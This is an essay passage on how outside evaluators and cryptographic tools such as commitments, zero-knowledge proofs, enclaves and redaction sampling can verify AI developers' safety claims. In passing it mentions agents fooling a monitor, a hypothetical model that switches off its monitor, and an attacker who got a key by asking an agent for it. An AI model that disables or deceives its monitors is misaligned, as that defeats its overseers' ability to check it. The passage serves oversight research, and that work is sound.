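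Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and says nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

### Grades and checklists

These arrangements differ so much that a reader learns very little from being told only that outsiders "reviewed" a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence a review deserves. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

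With such a grade, readers would have known that METR's October review, based on one internal document, deserved less weight than its eleven-week study at Anthropic. But the grade describes the auditor's confidence, not how much the public can check, so an auditor could reach the top level and publish only two paragraphs.

Reporting standards apply to the text that readers receive. METR contributed to two standards, STREAM and AEF-1, according to METR's *Careers*. STREAM, which initially covered tests for chemical and biological weapons, lists what a report should explain about each test, including how the developer built and scored it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability, and how the results compare with human performance. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work. If a report is required to describe how testers drew out the model's ability, readers can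 easily notice when that description is missing. Neither standard can reveal a test that the developer never mentions.

### METR's terms of October 2026

METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment in October 2026 and applied it to its reports on Anthropic the next month. For those reports, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding "depended significantly on redacted information". Under the older terms, which still governed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could veto publication.

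With these two rights, METR can give readers one of three notices. If it reports no redactions, readers have METR's full text. If it reports redactions but says that no finding significantly depended on them, readers should be able to follow the main reasoning from what remains. If it says that a finding did depend on redacted information, as in the study of Anthropic's research speed, readers have to take part of that finding on trust.

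The right also means that readers should worry when a METR report lacks a notice that nothing important is missing, because METR could easily have included one if it were true. Readers can infer this only if they know METR was free to write the notice, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish their terms before they start an evaluation.

METR judges dependence by its own findings, as it did in May, and decides what counts as "significantly". It cannot restore a redacted passage. The right also does not help with evidence that the company never provided, because METR cannot say whether evidence it has not read would have changed its findings.

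### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company has made public claims that together cover every important question about losing control of AI. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them, and to publish as much of it as they can.

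Apollo's four claims partly address the complaint about vagueness, since a developer and an evaluator can agree on sharper wording. They address the complaint about coverage less well, because an investigator who is free to follow a strange result may find a danger that nobody has yet made a claim about.

Under the standard that Cotra calls "evidence transparency", readers have to trust that the evaluator is not lying, but don't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. The standard would help companies copy one another's safety methods and let outside scientists join the debate. These scientists' incentives differ from those of a company's employees, because they gain much less from faster progress but a catastrophe would harm them just as much.

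Publication also lets people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't always tell a careless investigation from an excellent one. A company could then hire the most lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Discussing METR's team at Anthropic, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know how the evaluator ran it.

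Cotra's main example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. That seems somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI kept most of METR's extracts from the agents' raw reasoning out of the public version. But readers got estimates of how much data was missing, so they could disagree with METR about what the sample showed.

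In an earlier essay, Cotra considered a far more radical version, "total research transparency", which the AI Futures Project had proposed as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Everyone could see almost anything that an AI researcher could see, except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customer data and a little other sensitive information. Regulators could then check compliance directly, and researchers at rival companies would spot violations quickly. A company would also find it much harder to train a model with a secret loyalty to its owners. Cotra concedes that the plan would mean losing intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China.

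### Rivals, attackers and evaluators with weak locks

Developers' most common objection is that publication would help rivals. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and offers evaluators deep access instead. A detailed account of how one company monitors its training, for example, could let rivals train both more safely and faster.

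Misuse is a better reason for withholding some evidence, such as a recipe for a pathogen. Cotra's case is mainly about loss of control, where less of the evidence amounts to instructions for causing harm. But developers train models on public text, so a detailed account of how agents fooled a monitor might teach later models to do the same. An evaluator could reduce that risk by publishing how often each method worked and leaving out the exact steps.

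Weak security at an evaluator is an argument against sharing secrets with it confidentially, but not against publishing them. METR (2026) traced the theft of its access key in March to a researcher who had put an AI-written program online with a flaw that silently disabled its login check. The attacker asked an agent running there for the key, then used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The researcher had no access to sensitive information.

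The attack in May came closer to a serious leak. METR had accidentally put some output from sensitive models into a database of less sensitive material, and a bug in a public website could expose that database. The attackers apparently never found the bug, but an independent security researcher did. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. It has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a head of security.

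Embedding evaluators on the developer's premises reduces this risk because they need fewer copies of secret files. It does not solve another problem with confidentiality, which is that the people who know most about a company's models have to be the most careful about discussing them in public. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and warns that even confirming a lack of access to something can reveal a secret.

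### Sealed envelopes

Cryptography can guarantee a few facts about a hidden document even if readers don't trust its owner. The simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The developer runs the full text of its report through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text that produces the same one. If a regulator later reads the full report, it can repeat the calculation to confirm that the developer hasn't altered the text since publishing the string.

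A short secret can be guessed from its hash. If a developer published a hash of "15%" alone, a rival could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number before hashing, and keeps that number secret until it reveals the text. It can also hash each passage separately, so that it can later reveal one without revealing the rest.

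Commitments take very little computation, since an ordinary laptop can hash a 300-page report in a fraction of a second. But they show only that the text has not changed, not that it is true.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a seller tells a colour-blind buyer that one of two balls is red and the other green, though they look identical to the buyer. The buyer puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A seller who can see the colours always answers correctly, while a bluffer is right half the time and has less than one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the buyer is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

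Software turns each step of an AI model's calculation into equations and produces a proof that they all hold. A developer could commit to its model and then prove that this exact model produced a particular score on a particular test. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated such proofs on several models, using a public test and keeping the weights secret.

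The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in under 15 minutes. Without a proof, a run of that size takes about a second. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes.

At 15 minutes each, proving 400 runs would take 100 hours, or $200 if a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour. But an agent calls its model many times during one task. At 50 calls per task, a proof for the hypothetical 400-task test would cost $10,000. For a model 100 times larger, it might cost around $1 million if the cost grew in proportion to the model's size. These figures are rough, since proof systems have become faster since 2024. A large developer could afford such a proof for one important test, but could hardly afford one for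 every test it runs.

Proving facts about training is even harder. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved such facts in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than current language models. Their method hides the training data and the weights but not the model's architecture, which many AI developers also want to keep secret.

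### Locked chips

Secure hardware requires much less computation. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its data so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The developer can load its model weights and the evaluator can load secret test questions without either seeing the other's data, because the enclave releases only the score.

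Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) that the protection slowed the chip by less than 7% for most language-model queries. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a joint evaluation of this kind with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The partners used GPT-2, a small public model, and public biology questions in place of their real secrets, so the trial showed that the method works without protecting anything valuable.

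The user of an enclave has to trust its manufacturer and whoever holds the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, using a device they built for under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the enclaves of recent Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could forge the signed statement about which program was running. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a developer has if the enclave is in its own data centre. A test meant to catch a dishonest developer should therefore run on a machine held by someone else.

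### A valid proof of the wrong test

These methods apply only to the document, model or test that someone submits. In the hypothetical case of the model that switches off its monitor, the developer could commit to the release version, run the 400 tasks in an enclave and publish valid proof of the 3% result without having to mention the version that scored 15%.

The developer could also repeat a test and keep the best result. Suppose a model's true rate is 12%, above the 10% limit, and the developer runs the test twenty times, each time on a fresh set of 100 tasks. By luck alone, the lowest of the twenty results will typically be about 6%. The developer could give a valid proof of that result, and discarding the other 19 would not weaken the proof.

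A register of sealed plans would help with both tricks. The developer would publish a commitment to each test plan before starting the test, and another to the result. If outsiders could see 40 sealed plans but only 38 results, they could ask about the other two without learning what any test contained. A developer could still run a test without registering it, so someone would need a second record to compare with the register, such as the company's logs of computer use. (At OpenAI, METR used the agents' message board in this way.)

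### Checking 30 redactions out of 200

Commitments are more immediately useful for spot checks. Imagine a long risk report with 200 redactions, of which five are improper because they hide text that is neither secret nor dangerous. A reviewer picks 30 at random and compares them with the full text. The reviewer misses all five only if every one of them is among the 170 that nobody checks. The chance of that is

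(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) × (166/196) ≈ 0.44.

So a check of 30 misses every problem 44% of the time. If the reviewer checks 90, the first fraction becomes 110/200, the others fall in the same way, and the chance of missing them all is about 5%.

| Improper redactions among the 200 | Chance of missing them all with 30 checks | With 90 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 55% |
| 5 | 44% | 5% |
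| 20 | 3% | Almost none |

Sampling is good at catching a company that habitually redacts improperly, but it can easily miss a single decisive redaction. To have a 95% chance of finding one improper redaction among 200, a reviewer would have to check 190 of them. A sensible reviewer would therefore read every redaction in the most important passages, such as those about whether a model crossed a safety limit, and sample the rest.

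These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every improper redaction in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the chance of reporting no problems after 90 checks rises from about 5% to 28%. Better explanations from the developer, or a second reader, may then help more than a larger sample.

The developer must fix the full text and the list of redactions before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, it could wait to learn which 30 redactions the reviewer had chosen, then rewrite the hidden text behind any improper ones to make them look justified. The reviewer would find 30 proper redactions but learn nothing about the other 170. If the developer publishes a commitment to every passage beforehand, the reviewer can check that each opened passage is unchanged.

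The draw also has to be unpredictable, because a developer that knew the sample in advance could put its improper redactions elsewhere. The two sides could agree beforehand to use the random numbers that a public source publishes at a set time after the developer has sealed the text.

A developer could still pad the list. If it added 800 harmless redactions to the original 200, a check of 90 would miss all five improper ones 62% of the time. The reviewer should therefore set the sample size after seeing how many redactions there are, and treat a large number of trivial ones as a problem in itself.

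### Four possible judges of materiality

A random check can establish that a redaction hides what the developer says it hides. Someone still has to decide whether the hidden material would have changed a reader's mind. The developer, its chosen evaluator, an independent panel or a public authority could make that judgment, and they differ in what they know and what they can do.

| Judge | Can it discover evidence that nobody submitted? | Why might it favour secrecy? | Can it order the text restored? |
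|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, in its own records | Bad evidence can delay a product or bring lawsuits | Yes |
| Chosen evaluator | Sometimes, if it works inside the company | It wants the company to invite it back | No |
| Independent panel | Rarely | It may be cautious about secrets it doesn't fully understand | Only if a contract or law says so |
| Public authority | Yes, if it can demand records | National security, or loyalty to a domestic industry | Yes, if the law allows |

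The developer can decide what to redact quickly and without showing its secrets to anyone else. That is probably good enough for minor cuts, such as a supplier's name. Its judgment is least reliable on a result like the hypothetical 15%, because publishing that figure would show that the developer broke its own limit.

An evaluator chosen by the developer knows the science and can often tell which missing details would matter to another expert. METR earns a small part of its income by helping the European AI Office, so its incentives do not all favour the companies. Developers could make their evaluators more independent by letting somebody else pick one from an approved list, but the evaluator could still judge redactions by how they affect its own conclusions instead of the public's.

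An independent panel could include an engineer, a security specialist and people who would have to live with the risk. Medicine offers a partial precedent. In 2014, Johnson & Johnson let Yale University's YODA Project decide which outside researchers could use data from its clinical trials. Approved researchers generally work with the data on a secure platform. The company gave up control over who sees the files without publishing them, but the project does not decide whether a missing fact is material.

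A panel could test materiality more directly than any arrangement tried so far in AI. Its members would read the public version first and write down their conclusions, then read the full text and say whether they had changed their minds. If several had, the redactions would be material by definition. The panel would be too small to represent the public, part-time members might take months, and each member would add a risk of leaks. It would work best on a short list of disputed redactions, perhaps those an evaluator had flagged.

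Only a public authority has the legal power to insist on access. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the platform, already decides which outside researchers qualify to study data from very large online platforms. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator rules on the objection. The researchers choose their own questions within the risks that the law covers, and they must publish their results free of charge.

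For AI, an authority would need staff who can judge whether a company's claim of trade secrecy is justified. At present it would probably borrow them from outside organizations. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and is partnering with Britain's AI Security Institute, so the same few experts could end up advising the official who reviews their earlier judgment. An authority also answers to a government that may want its country's AI companies to stay ahead, and so could find the argument that disclosure helps rivals more persuasive than the public would.
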